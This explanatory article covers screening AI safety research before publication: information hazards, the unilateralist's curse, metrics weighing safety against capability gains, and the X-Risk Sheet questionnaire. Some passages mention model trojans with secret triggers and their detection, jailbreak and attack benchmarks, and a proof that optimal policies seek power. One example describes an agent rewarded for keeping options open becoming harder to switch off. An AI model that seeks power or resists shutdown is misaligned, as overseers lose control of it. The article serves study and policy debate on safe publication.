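# Screening AI safety research before publication

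## What is screened before publication, and why

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. It includes ways of training a model to follow instructions, tests for dangerous abilities, methods for studying what happens inside a neural network, and defences against theft and misuse. Researchers publish much of this work openly, as is customary in machine learning, which lets others check results, correct them and build on them. But a result that makes one system safer can also help someone build a more powerful system or attack one, so some organisations review safety research before publication.

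A screen is any procedure used before releasing research to decide whether, when and to whom to disclose it. It may be a checklist that one researcher fills in alone, or a chain of approvals inside a company that builds frontier models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, went as far as keeping results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

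### Research with two uses

Biologists have argued about this for longer than computer scientists. They use the term "dual-use research of concern", which *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) defines as research that can benefit humanity but also carries substantial potential risk. The AI counterpart is dual-use safety research, which aims to reduce risks from AI but whose results can also raise AI capabilities or help someone cause harm.

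Safety research has a good aim, but its results can still be harmful. The bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that focusing on researchers' intentions misses how harm arises later, as other people share and repurpose the work. A list of forbidden topics is not enough either. United States policy on dual-use biology covers seven types of experiment on a fixed list of organisms, and Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that it is easy to imagine hazardous work the policy doesn't cover. They see no clear line between dangerous and benign information, and in the wide area between the two, somebody has to use judgement.

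Publication of safety research can do harm in three ways.

Safety research can raise general capabilities, meaning how well a system does ordinary tasks such as reasoning, planning, prediction and coding. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite RLHF as a safety technique with capabilities externalities, which are performance gains that come as a side effect of safety gains. They also mention a less obvious version, in which developers reuse a safety advance to make a system fit for deployment.

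AI safety research is screened before publication because it can help someone misuse or attack a system. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, advice for people on a training course, gives the example of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures whether AI models can assist with dangerous biology. Developers need such a benchmark to find and restrain this ability before they deploy a model. A malicious reader could use the same code and data to learn which model would be most useful to him and how to get harmful answers from it.

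Safety research can also reveal sensitive information about a developer's models or methods. One example is research on how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Bucknall and colleagues think that developers could work together on general standards for protecting weights, but that each developer's own security measures must stay confidential because the details could reveal weaknesses in existing defences. A paper that demonstrates a security method by describing the developer's own defences could expose those weaknesses.

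A single paper can do harm in more than one of these ways. A published test of whether a model knows how to make chemical or biological weapons may both guide someone trying to make them and expose information that a government keeps secret for its own reasons.

### Information hazard and differential technological development

The general name for such risks, information hazards, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks that arise when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition leaves out false information, though that can do harm too. Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a capable reader can complete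 without the details; sometimes knowing that a thing is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public and so saves an adversary the trouble of searching. These distinctions matter for a screen because they limit what each remedy can do. Cutting a dataset out of a paper deals with a data hazard but not an idea hazard, and a conspicuous cut may create an attention hazard, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the concealed material is valuable. Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect, and three of his types fit the three harms above fairly well: the development hazard (progress in a field brings dangerous abilities, whoever has them), the enemy hazard (an opponent grows stronger) and the intellectual property hazard (a competitor obtains a firm's knowledge). He catalogues the hazards but does not estimate how common or how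 serious the harms are, and he says that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

Differential technological development concerns the order in which technologies are invented. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* starts from the claim that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but people can influence the rate and perhaps the sequence of development. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear before weapons. On this view, work that advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it is done by a country one regards as responsible. Almost any useful safety result will raise capabilities a little, so the principle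 favours a safety paper if it advances safety more than capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of the AI Safety Book, gives researchers roughly this advice. The principle does not settle which technologies to slow and which to speed up, though. In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers, because he thought it would help against other risks.

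### The five parts of a screen

Screens differ a great deal in formality, but each can be described by the same five parts.

1. The submission. Researchers may submit a plan before they do the work, a finished paper, or separate pieces such as the central insight, the code, the training data and the trained model. Lewis and colleagues would rather have the decision early, before the hazardous information exists.
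2. The decider. This may be the author, a colleague, a manager, a journal editor, a government board or an outside panel.
3. The test. The decider has to answer some question about the work, for instance whether it helps defenders more than attackers.
4. The default. This is what happens if nobody decides. In most of machine learning the paper comes out. Information about nuclear weapons in the United States is "born secret", and stays classified until a formal evaluation releases it.
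5. The outcomes. The decider can publish the work, delay it, redact part of it, restrict it to some readers or withhold it.

Choosing who should decide is difficult. Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that researchers know their subject but rarely have training in risk assessment. It has raised the idea of a pool of outside experts, from security specialists to science fiction writers, who would advise under nondisclosure agreements. But each added reviewer slows the process, and researchers may avoid one that is too cumbersome, so Partnership on AI also suggests a quick way to clear low-risk work. Where reviewers are scarce, a large share of cases will be settled by default.

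The outcomes also vary more than the list suggests. A delay can last until a fixed date, until someone has built a countermeasure, or until another group comes close to the same result. Restricted access can be limited to a few named colleagues or open to anyone who asks and passes a check. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether language models refuse to help with cyberattacks while still helping with ordinary security work, has a weaker restriction. Its developers acknowledge that attackers could use it to study where a model's refusals stop, and they release it only for lawful, authorised safety research, with a licence and warnings. These terms do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to respect a licence.

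Lewis and colleagues describe a case of screening in biology. In 2013, a group of researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one that the antitoxins for the seven known types did not neutralise. They submitted two papers and asked the journal for permission to leave out the gene sequence, which they would ordinarily have put in a public database. The editors agreed after finding that no treatment existed, and the papers were published with the sequence withheld.

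### Wrong release and wrong hold

Screening can fail by releasing harmful work or by holding back work that should have been published.

Withholding the botulinum sequence now looks like a mistake. Without it, few laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. Other laboratories that later obtained strains of the organism found that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The danger that had justified the secrecy was largely a mistake, and the secrecy had made this harder to discover. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes the same problem in software, where nobody can reproduce a scientific claim if the code is withheld.

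It is harder to show that publishing something was a mistake, because critics and defenders can disagree about the same publication for years. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice. Some experts said that the paper showed how to make smallpox resist its vaccine and should never have been published. Others thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and so prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues consider the hazard much greater than in the botulinum case and would have asked for stronger reasons to disclose, but they do not claim that the publication has hurt anyone.

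A laboratory that withholds a paper today can publish it next month, but it cannot recall a paper it has published or make readers forget the idea. This is the main argument for withholding a paper when in doubt. *Existential Risks* says of secrets in general that once many people share one, it becomes extremely hard to stop it from spreading further. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist is enough to release a hazard "irretrievably". Lewis and colleagues add that underestimating a hazard usually has larger consequences than overestimating it.

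One could object, on behalf of open science, that lifting a hold does not recover the months in which nobody built a defence, and the objection has force. Someone also has to review the decision to hold the work, and the outsiders who might have noticed the error never saw it. Partnership on AI suggests that researchers announce a date on which they will reconsider, which helps. It also warns that a company may present an overly restrictive policy as responsible publication when the real purpose is to protect its intellectual property.

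There is a further difficulty when several groups have the same result. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, show that such groups will release too much even if all of them want only the common good. Let the true value of releasing the result be V*, and suppose that it is negative. Each of N groups estimates V* with an independent random error, whose cumulative distribution function is F, and publishes if its estimate comes out above zero. The probability that any one group makes the mistake is

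p = 1 − F(−V*)

and the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and V* is −1, a single group publishes wrongly about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about one half. Because one publication is enough to make the work public, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

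One remedy is for each group to set a higher threshold for publishing. In a version of the model where the true value is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, four groups do best if each publishes only when its estimate exceeds 1. Laboratories that read the same papers and talk to each other will not make fully independent errors, so the real effect is probably smaller. The opposite problem arises when any one member of a committee can veto a paper. The decision then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so the committee will hold back too many papers that should be published.

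### Publishing is also sharing

Publication is the only one of the five outcomes that gives no control over who reads the work. A paper on an open server is available to laboratories in the United States and China on the same day, so publishing it also means sharing it with every rival state. Some of that sharing is welcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda meant to inform international coordination, includes AI tools that favour defenders against cyberattack. A country may well want its rivals to have better defences, but it may not want them to have the detailed knowledge of attacks that went into building the tools.

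Governments have little left to decide about work that is already public. For results that screening has delayed, redacted, restricted or withheld, the open question is whether a state can use the reasons for keeping them from the public to judge if it is safe to show them to a rival.

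## Measuring safety gains against capability gains

A reviewer who fears that a safety paper will speed up AI development can try to measure the effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a test that measures both safety and general capabilities. The paper offers it as advice to researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI (the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential), not as a rule for editors or laboratory managers. Reviewers could still use it for screening, because authors can take both measurements before they release anything.

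### Two measurements and two standards

Hendrycks and Mazeika note that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model avoids more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it maliciously. Researchers therefore need further argument before they can count a rise in general capabilities as a safety gain or loss.

Their illustration plots three models by safety and general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better than A on the safety metric and is about equally capable. Model C also scores better on safety, but it is more capable than A, and that increase is its capabilities externality. Model B is the clearer improvement because model C's added capability might reduce or increase risk.

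To find out whether a new method resembles B or C, researchers take two steps:

1. They measure how much the method improves a safety metric. For anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was built for, the usual metric is a score for how well the detector separates unusual inputs from normal ones.
2. They measure what the method does to correlates of general capabilities, meaning scores that tend to rise as models get better at most things. The paper's examples are reward in Atari games and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

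Researchers can hold their results to one of two standards. Under the ratio standard, a method should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, so some capability gain is acceptable if the safety gain is large enough. Under the stricter minimal-externalities standard, the method should leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this standard to researchers who want to be more cautious. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, makes minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars, on the grounds that large-scale safety research has to be cautious.

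Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection to argue that the stricter standard is achievable. Among ordinary image models, more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could raise the safety score by training a better classifier. But their chart also shows that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy. This refutes the idea that safety and capability always improve together, though anomaly detection in image models is a favourable case because both safety and capability have clean metrics.

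### Human preferences and truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika are much less favourable to RLHF. Developers were using it to train language models to match user preferences across general tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model towards their preferences on these tasks can make it more intelligent in general. The objection depends on whose preferences the developer models and what those preferences are about. They suggest that researchers could instead model lasting human values, including knowledge and friendship, and so limit the gain in capabilities.

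They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. An honest model reports what it believes. Improving accuracy is a capability gain, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. A screen could divide other broad goals in the same way and ask researchers which component their paper improves.

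The paper supports these verdicts on RLHF and truthfulness with arguments about what the training rewards, but it has no before-and-after measurements. Measurements came two years later and are more relevant to some of the claims than to others.

### Why a ratio is a poor test

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "ratio" loosely and give no formula. The obvious one divides the change in safety, ΔS, by the change in capability, ΔC:

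R = ΔS / ΔC

The following numbers are invented. Model A scores 70 on an anomaly-detection metric and 80 on an accuracy test. Models B, C and D each come from a different method.

| Model | Safety score | Accuracy | ΔS | ΔC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | – | – | – |
| B | 76 | 80.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| C | 78 | 84 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 90 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

Model B has the best ratio, and Model D has the largest safety gain. A reviewer who applied the minimal-externalities standard would approve B and block D. Under the ratio standard, the reviewer might approve both, but would first have to choose a minimum ratio, because the formula doesn't include one.

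The scale used to measure capability also affects the result. Suppose that two other papers each raise a safety score by 4 points, but one raises accuracy from 60% to 62% and the other from 98% to 99%. If capability is measured in percentage points, the ratios of safety gain to capability gain are 2 and 4, so the second paper looks better. It is just as reasonable to measure capability by the share of errors removed, which is 5% for the first paper and 50% for the second. The ratios are then 0.8 and 0.08, so the first paper looks better by a factor of ten. An author who wants to publish can therefore choose the scale that makes the paper look better without misreporting anything.

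The ratio fails when capability changes little or not at all, which is the result researchers should aim for under the stricter standard. If capability does not change, the formula divides by zero. If it changes by a tenth of a point, which may be only noise between training runs, the ratio is enormous, and its sign depends on the direction of the noise. The ratio is also −3 both for a method that raises safety by 6 points and lowers accuracy by 2 points, and for one that lowers safety by 6 points and raises accuracy by 2 points, although anyone concerned with safety would want the first and reject the second.

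### Distance from the trend line

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a better idea when they explain why they prefer to avoid externalities. They write that safety research should improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default". Capabilities will rise anyway, and some safety scores will rise with them, so what matters is how much the research improves safety beyond that.

Their chart of image models suggests how to calculate it. Plot many ordinary models by capability, C, and safety score, S, and fit a line through them:

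S = α + βC

The slope β is the amount of safety that usually comes with one more point of capability. A method that changes capability by ΔC would then change safety by βΔC by default, and the excess is

E = ΔS − βΔC

which is how far the method has moved the model above or below the line. Suppose that β is 2 in the invented example. Model B has an excess of 6 − 1 = 5. For model C it is 8 − 8 = 0, so the method has done nothing for safety that a generally better model would not have done, and its ratio of 2 is just the slope of the line. Model D has an excess of 20 − 8 = 12.

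The excess is defined even when capability does not change. It also distinguishes the two methods that had the same ratio of −3, since it is 10 for the method that improves safety and −10 for the other. Expressing accuracy as a fraction instead of a percentage does not affect the excess, because the slope changes to match. Switching from accuracy to the share of errors removed can affect it, because a relationship that is linear on one scale may be curved on the other.

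It also has weaknesses. A method that lowers accuracy by 5 points and leaves safety unchanged gets an excess of 10, so a reviewer also has to check that safety rose. Ordinary models don't sit exactly on the line, and if they typically miss it by 3 points, an excess of 2 is weak evidence of an effect. The slope also depends on which models someone plots, and as of 2022 nobody had plotted any for most kinds of safety research.

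### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) drew many of these plots for language models in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. Hendrycks and Mazeika are co-authors, so the paper continues their programme and is not an independent check on it.

To measure capability, the researchers collected the scores of 27 base models (models before fine-tuning for conversation) and 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks in subjects such as common-sense reasoning, mathematics and medicine. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. A model's capabilities score is its value on this combination. Among the chat models that the paper lists, the scores ranged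 from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The capabilities score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models', so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

The researchers then ranked the chat models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. They set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

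| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reading long passages, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| The same, by public vote | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
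| Avoiding social bias in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology part | −87.5% |

The calibration row compares models by accuracy on one benchmark instead of by the capabilities score. The capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. By that measure, about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with capability. Many also correlate with the computing power used in training. A laboratory could improve its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

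The results fit what Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued about truthfulness. TruthfulQA behaves like a test of accuracy, while calibration can vary independently of accuracy. The two human-preference benchmarks also follow capability, as expected if users prefer smarter models. The negative figures at the bottom of the table are for problems that got worse in more capable models, so safety researchers cannot rely on general progress to fix them.

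These figures describe the models of 2024. Bucknall and colleagues also gave RLHF as an example in 2025, but that does not confirm the correlations. There is reason to expect the correlations to change. Researchers built ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from examples that fooled the best models of its day. Ren and colleagues think it may have measured something distinct from capabilities in those earlier models, but by 2024 its correlation with them was 81.5%. They recommend rechecking safety benchmarks as training methods change, and this applies to any screen that relies on the 2024 table.

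### From many models to one paper

A correlation across models shows how a safety score usually changes as models improve. Reviewers screening a paper have to decide about its method, and the correlation doesn't measure that method's effect on a particular model.

The clearest illustration is in the paper itself. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, has a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models. RMS calibration error, another measure of roughly the same thing, has 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms. Let c be the confidence a model states and p the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Averaged over the model's answers,

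Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term shrinks as the model becomes very accurate, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80% of questions correctly but always states 95% confidence. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1825, of which 0.0225 comes from miscalibration. If a researcher finds a way to make it state 80% instead, the score falls to 0.16 with no change in accuracy. This is a pure safety gain, but the Brier score correlates almost perfectly with capability across models, so a screen that rejected papers for using such metrics would wrongly hold this one. A second model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be certain scores 0.10. Comparing the two by Brier score would wrongly favor the second model, which is overconfident by ten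 points, over the first, which is now perfectly calibrated.

Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers hold the model constant, but they advise against relying on this because agreements about how to use a benchmark tend to lapse once it becomes popular. In earlier work on corrupted images, researchers had measures that controlled for capability but gradually stopped using them. That risk is a good reason to choose different benchmarks, but it is not evidence against a paper that did hold the model constant.

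A paper's method might also improve capabilities when the correlation is low. More capable models are not automatically more resistant to jailbreaks, but someone might achieve resistance by training a model to reason longer about each request, and the same training might help with mathematics. Only measuring capabilities before and after the training would show this. Because the correlation is based on rankings, it shows whether more capable models tend to have higher safety scores, but not how much higher. The reviewer needs that slope to calculate the excess.

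Ren and colleagues' measure of capability is the part of their work that a screen could use. An author could run the original and modified models on the same benchmarks, calculate a capabilities score for each, and use the difference as ΔC. This would be harder to manipulate than the result of one convenient test. The twelve benchmarks used in 2024 would need replacing first, because none of them has a model write software or carry out a long task on a computer. A method that greatly improved a coding agent could therefore pass as having no externality.

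Even good benchmarks measure only the model the author trained. They miss what other people will do with the idea, and they don't apply to a theoretical result with no model to test. Hendrycks and Mazeika add a written questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, in an appendix for authors to discuss such considerations.

### Should safety researchers avoid all externalities?

People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which standard to apply. Early in 2023, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* appeared on an online forum about AI risk. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that people describe capabilities and alignment as separate directions but that "they're almost the same thing", since progress on each had helped the other. Two commenters rejected this as a defence of building more capable models, but disagreed about what safety researchers should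 do.

A researcher who had done early work on learning from human feedback argued in the comments on the *Transcript* that what matters is how safe AI systems are at a given level of capability, because reaching that level sooner does not make the systems safer. This is close to measuring distance from a trend line. But the researcher thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, including RLHF, because safety researchers would give up realistic approaches for only small delays.

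The other commenter defended minimal externalities, arguing that plenty of safety work doesn't advance general capabilities, including most research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors), transparency, anomaly detection and honesty. The commenter accepted that the ratio correctly measures whether research does good, but thought it a bad rule for making decisions. In the commenter's view, researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, have strong incentives to build better models, and are good at persuading themselves. A rule to avoid externalities makes it harder for them to rationalize their choices. The commenter's main example was InstructGPT, OpenAI's model trained with human feedback, which in this account made ChatGPT arrive considerably sooner, spurred Google to compete and drew billions of dollars into the race.

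The RLHF researcher had three replies. The first was about what counts as a capability. Unreliable models and confident false statements keep companies from deploying AI, so robustness or honesty research that works will make products more valuable. The defender answered that an increase in commercial value is different from, and much smaller than, a rise in general capabilities, and that anyone who worried about every such effect would have to give up safety research. It is sensible to limit a screen to general capabilities, because benchmarks can at least approximate them and because almost any useful safety work has some commercial value.

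In the second reply, the researcher guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them cared about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. An extra tenth working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because of crowding and because computing power matters so much. The researcher called this a rough argument that should give way to the facts of a particular case. Screening is meant to find the particular papers that speed up AI, and a handful of papers could cause nearly all the acceleration even if the overall speedup is below 1%. A third participant suggested that safety researchers do have some of the most valuable ideas, such as human feedback. The RLHF researcher thought that where people concerned with safety had sped up AI, they had mostly done so on purpose, above all by training GPT-3, and not as a by-product of safety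 work.

The third reply was about responsibility. Anthropic had trained a conversational system much like ChatGPT and used it for research without publicity. To the RLHF researcher, this suggested that the damage came from how OpenAI launched its product, not from the research behind it. If so, interventions should target the product launch. But a laboratory that publishes a method cannot control how others launch products that use it, so the distinction is less reassuring to an author deciding whether to publish than to a company deciding whether to release a product.

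The same researcher proposed replacing the ratio with safety progress minus X times the acceleration of AI, where X is how bad a unit of acceleration is. Ten units of safety with one unit of capability would then usually be better than one unit of safety with none, although the latter has an infinite ratio. The formula has the same form as the excess over the trend line, but replaces β, a fact about existing models, with X, a judgement about the future. If each point of accuracy in the invented example counts as one unit of acceleration and X is 6, model D scores 20 − 24 = −4, even though it is 12 points above the line. Someone who sets X at 1 would get a score of 16 and publish it.

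ΔS is also hard to measure because a safety score taken in the year of publication can miss later benefits. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who began working full-time at OpenAI in 2017 recalls that most people in machine learning had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. The researcher worked on RLHF partly to make such training possible and to motivate work on fixing its flaws. None of this benefit would have appeared in that year's score. Counting it could justify a larger externality than the measurements would allow, but the defender of minimal externalities expects researchers to use such long-range arguments too freely.

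The two sides agreed on one point, that safety researchers should not build more powerful models sooner just to study the dangers earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already given a reason: safety researchers can study many important problems without such models, and can use the models once others have built them.

### The National Science Foundation's rule

The US National Science Foundation set a related condition for its AI safety funding programme. It excluded proposals that would make systems safer "primarily" by raising their scores on ordinary performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a plan to train a more accurate image model and report that it also detects anomalies better would be out of scope.

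The Foundation's rule is narrower than either standard in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, because it covers only how a project makes a system safer, not what else the project does. Model C in the invented example would break the rule if its safety gain came from its accuracy gain. Model D might well not, because most of its safety gain came from something else, and its 4 points of added accuracy would not count against it. In a forum discussion, one commenter noted that the rule did not clearly exclude work that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools for understanding models that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

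The rule also applies to funding proposals. Reviewers have no modified model to test yet, so they must judge from the applicants' description whether the research would mainly improve safety or ordinary performance, and the word "primarily" in the rule leaves them a good deal of discretion.

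## Questionnaires and judgement about later use

Theorems and papers that explain how an existing model works have no accuracy score, so reviewers have to rely on argument. Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet structures that argument as a fixed set of questions, which authors answer about their own paper and can include as an appendix. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* contains the blank form, a reason for each question and completed sheets for five papers.

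### The questions

The sheet has fifteen questions. In the first eight, authors explain how the work could reduce existential risk, for instance which failures it might prevent. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors answer questions 9 and 10 in writing, and questions 11 to 14 by ticking a box if the answer is yes. Question 15 leaves room for doubts and explanations.

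| Question | What authors answer | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Papers whose authors cannot make this case |
| 10. Red teaming | What is one way it speeds up capabilities or brings existential risks closer? | Drawbacks that authors would otherwise leave out |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Clear capabilities externalities |
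| 12. General goals | Does it help research towards prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or any of a long list of similar goals? | Contributions to capabilities outside the established tasks |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict this skill? | Skills that may simply rise with intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve along with, or because of, an advance in capabilities? | Safety gains that depend on building better models |

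Question 12 applies to the most papers, because authors should tick it even if their work only makes someone else's capabilities research easier. Its list includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, so most RLHF papers would qualify. Question 13 is a crude substitute for comparing scores across models, because a skill that correlates with general ability in people may not do so in machines. Mental arithmetic correlates with general ability in people, for example, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person and has no general ability.

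Authors tick question 8, earlier on the sheet, if their approach has the drawback of greatly reducing capability or economic value, because developers under competitive pressure may then refuse to use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick it for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to cause errors and lowers its ordinary accuracy. In question 9 they count the same loss in the method's favour. A paper can therefore look very safe on questions 9 to 14 because it describes a method few companies would adopt.

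The form has no pass mark, and according to its instructions, individual answers are not decisive. It is about as light as a screen can be, because the author who fills it in also decides whether to publish, and the paper is published by default whatever the answers.

### Two completed sheets

A trojan is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only in response to a secret trigger. The 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse* showed how to detect trojans and partly reconstruct their triggers. On the paper's sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer question 9 by saying that the method solves a problem very specific to trojans, so it is unlikely to improve general capabilities. For question 10, they suggest that reliable trojan detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more, and so make AI weapons more likely. They leave the four boxes empty and return to the military risk in question 15, where they argue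 that armed forces have strong incentives to use AI anyway and that the tools would also make it harder for an adversary to take control of a system. They are "fairly confident" that the work reduces risk overall.

This harm depends on what armies are willing to use rather than on what a model can do, so no capability benchmark could have revealed it. The questionnaire's checkboxes don't cover it either. It came up only because question 10 required a written answer, and Hendrycks and Mazeika then had to explain why the research was still worthwhile.

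*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) proves mathematically that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, the best strategy tends to be one that gains power and keeps options open. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer question 9 by saying that the work is theoretical, strengthens the case for taking the problem seriously and has no capabilities externalities. They answer question 10 with "N/A".

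The answer "N/A" is hard to accept, because an unlikely harm would have been enough for an answer, as it was for trojans, and one is easy to think of. A developer who learns that keeping options open helps with most goals could reward an agent for doing so, and might get an agent that is more capable and harder to switch off. Hendrycks and Mazeika also write, in an earlier appendix, that political leaders have an incentive to build power-seeking AI for strategic advantage. A proof that power is widely useful might add a little to that incentive. Both effects may be negligible, but if an author answers "N/A" instead of describing them and saying so, readers have to work out the possible harms themselves before they can dispute the answer.

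Hendrycks and Mazeika completed both sheets, and the contrast shows that the same people, using the same form, can look hard for harm in one paper and not at all in another. They wrote neither paper, so this is not quite a test of self-assessment, but researchers who need the publication have more reason to stop looking early.

They assessed their own work on the sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that measure whether an AI agent behaves morally. Under question 10 they admit that they modified a popular software library to make a language model generate text more efficiently, which "contributes to general capabilities research". Question 12 lists both efficiency and generation, but they left that box empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. The reason is sensible, although the question makes no exception for small effects. Across the five sheets they ticked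 only one of the twenty boxes in questions 11 to 14. A low count is natural because they picked the papers as examples of research that reduces risk, but this choice leaves authors without an example of a paper that ought to fail.

### Whether a fixed form helps

One critic on an online forum compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running an experiment. In the critic's experience, students mostly did what they wanted and adjusted the form just before the deadline. The critic also thought that authors could find some remote way that almost any AI paper reduces existential risk, and that wide use of the sheets would therefore encourage safetywashing.

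A colleague of Hendrycks, writing without his review, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they would exploit vagueness and social influence more. Authors can adapt a spoken claim about safety to each listener, but they can't do this with a printed sheet. If a paper is mostly about capabilities, its authors must either admit this on the sheet or commit to an argument that others can refute. Because the questions are fixed, critics can go straight to the points that authors would have preferred to skip. The colleague would have required a sheet only for papers that claim to be about safety or whose authors want safety funding, not for every conference paper, and expected reviewers to challenge wrong answers.

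This is a good defence of the sheet as a way to hold authors to account, but a weaker one of its use as a screen, because critics see a printed sheet only when they see the paper. To prevent a wrong release, someone other than the author has to read the sheet beforehand and be able to delay publication. A funder could do this, but the form does not provide for it.

Several teams have completed the sheet. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which is about learning from people with specialised knowledge, has one of the franker examples. It concedes that progress in reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will approve of) may raise capabilities and hasten existential risk. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, argues on its sheet that states which act as spoilers already understand the framework's lesson, so publishing it mostly helps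 everyone else. This claim is specific enough to challenge, but it would take an expert on those states to do so.

The sheet in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a warning, under the last question, that a model can pass such checks and still be unsafe. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to steer a model by altering its internal activity. According to its sheet, the method does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because the underlying model stays fixed. *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark for automated attacks on language models and for the models' ability to refuse harmful requests. Such attacks could help developers make AI more reliable, according to its sheet, which would strengthen the economic case for giving AI more autonomy.

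Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored *Representation Engineering* and *HarmBench*, so some of this use is their own. The examples show voluntary use between late 2022 and early 2024, but not how common it was. No funder or conference based a decision on the answers in any of them. The public only sees sheets from papers that came out, so the examples also can't show whether anyone completed a sheet and then withheld the paper.

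### Arguments about publishing interpretability research

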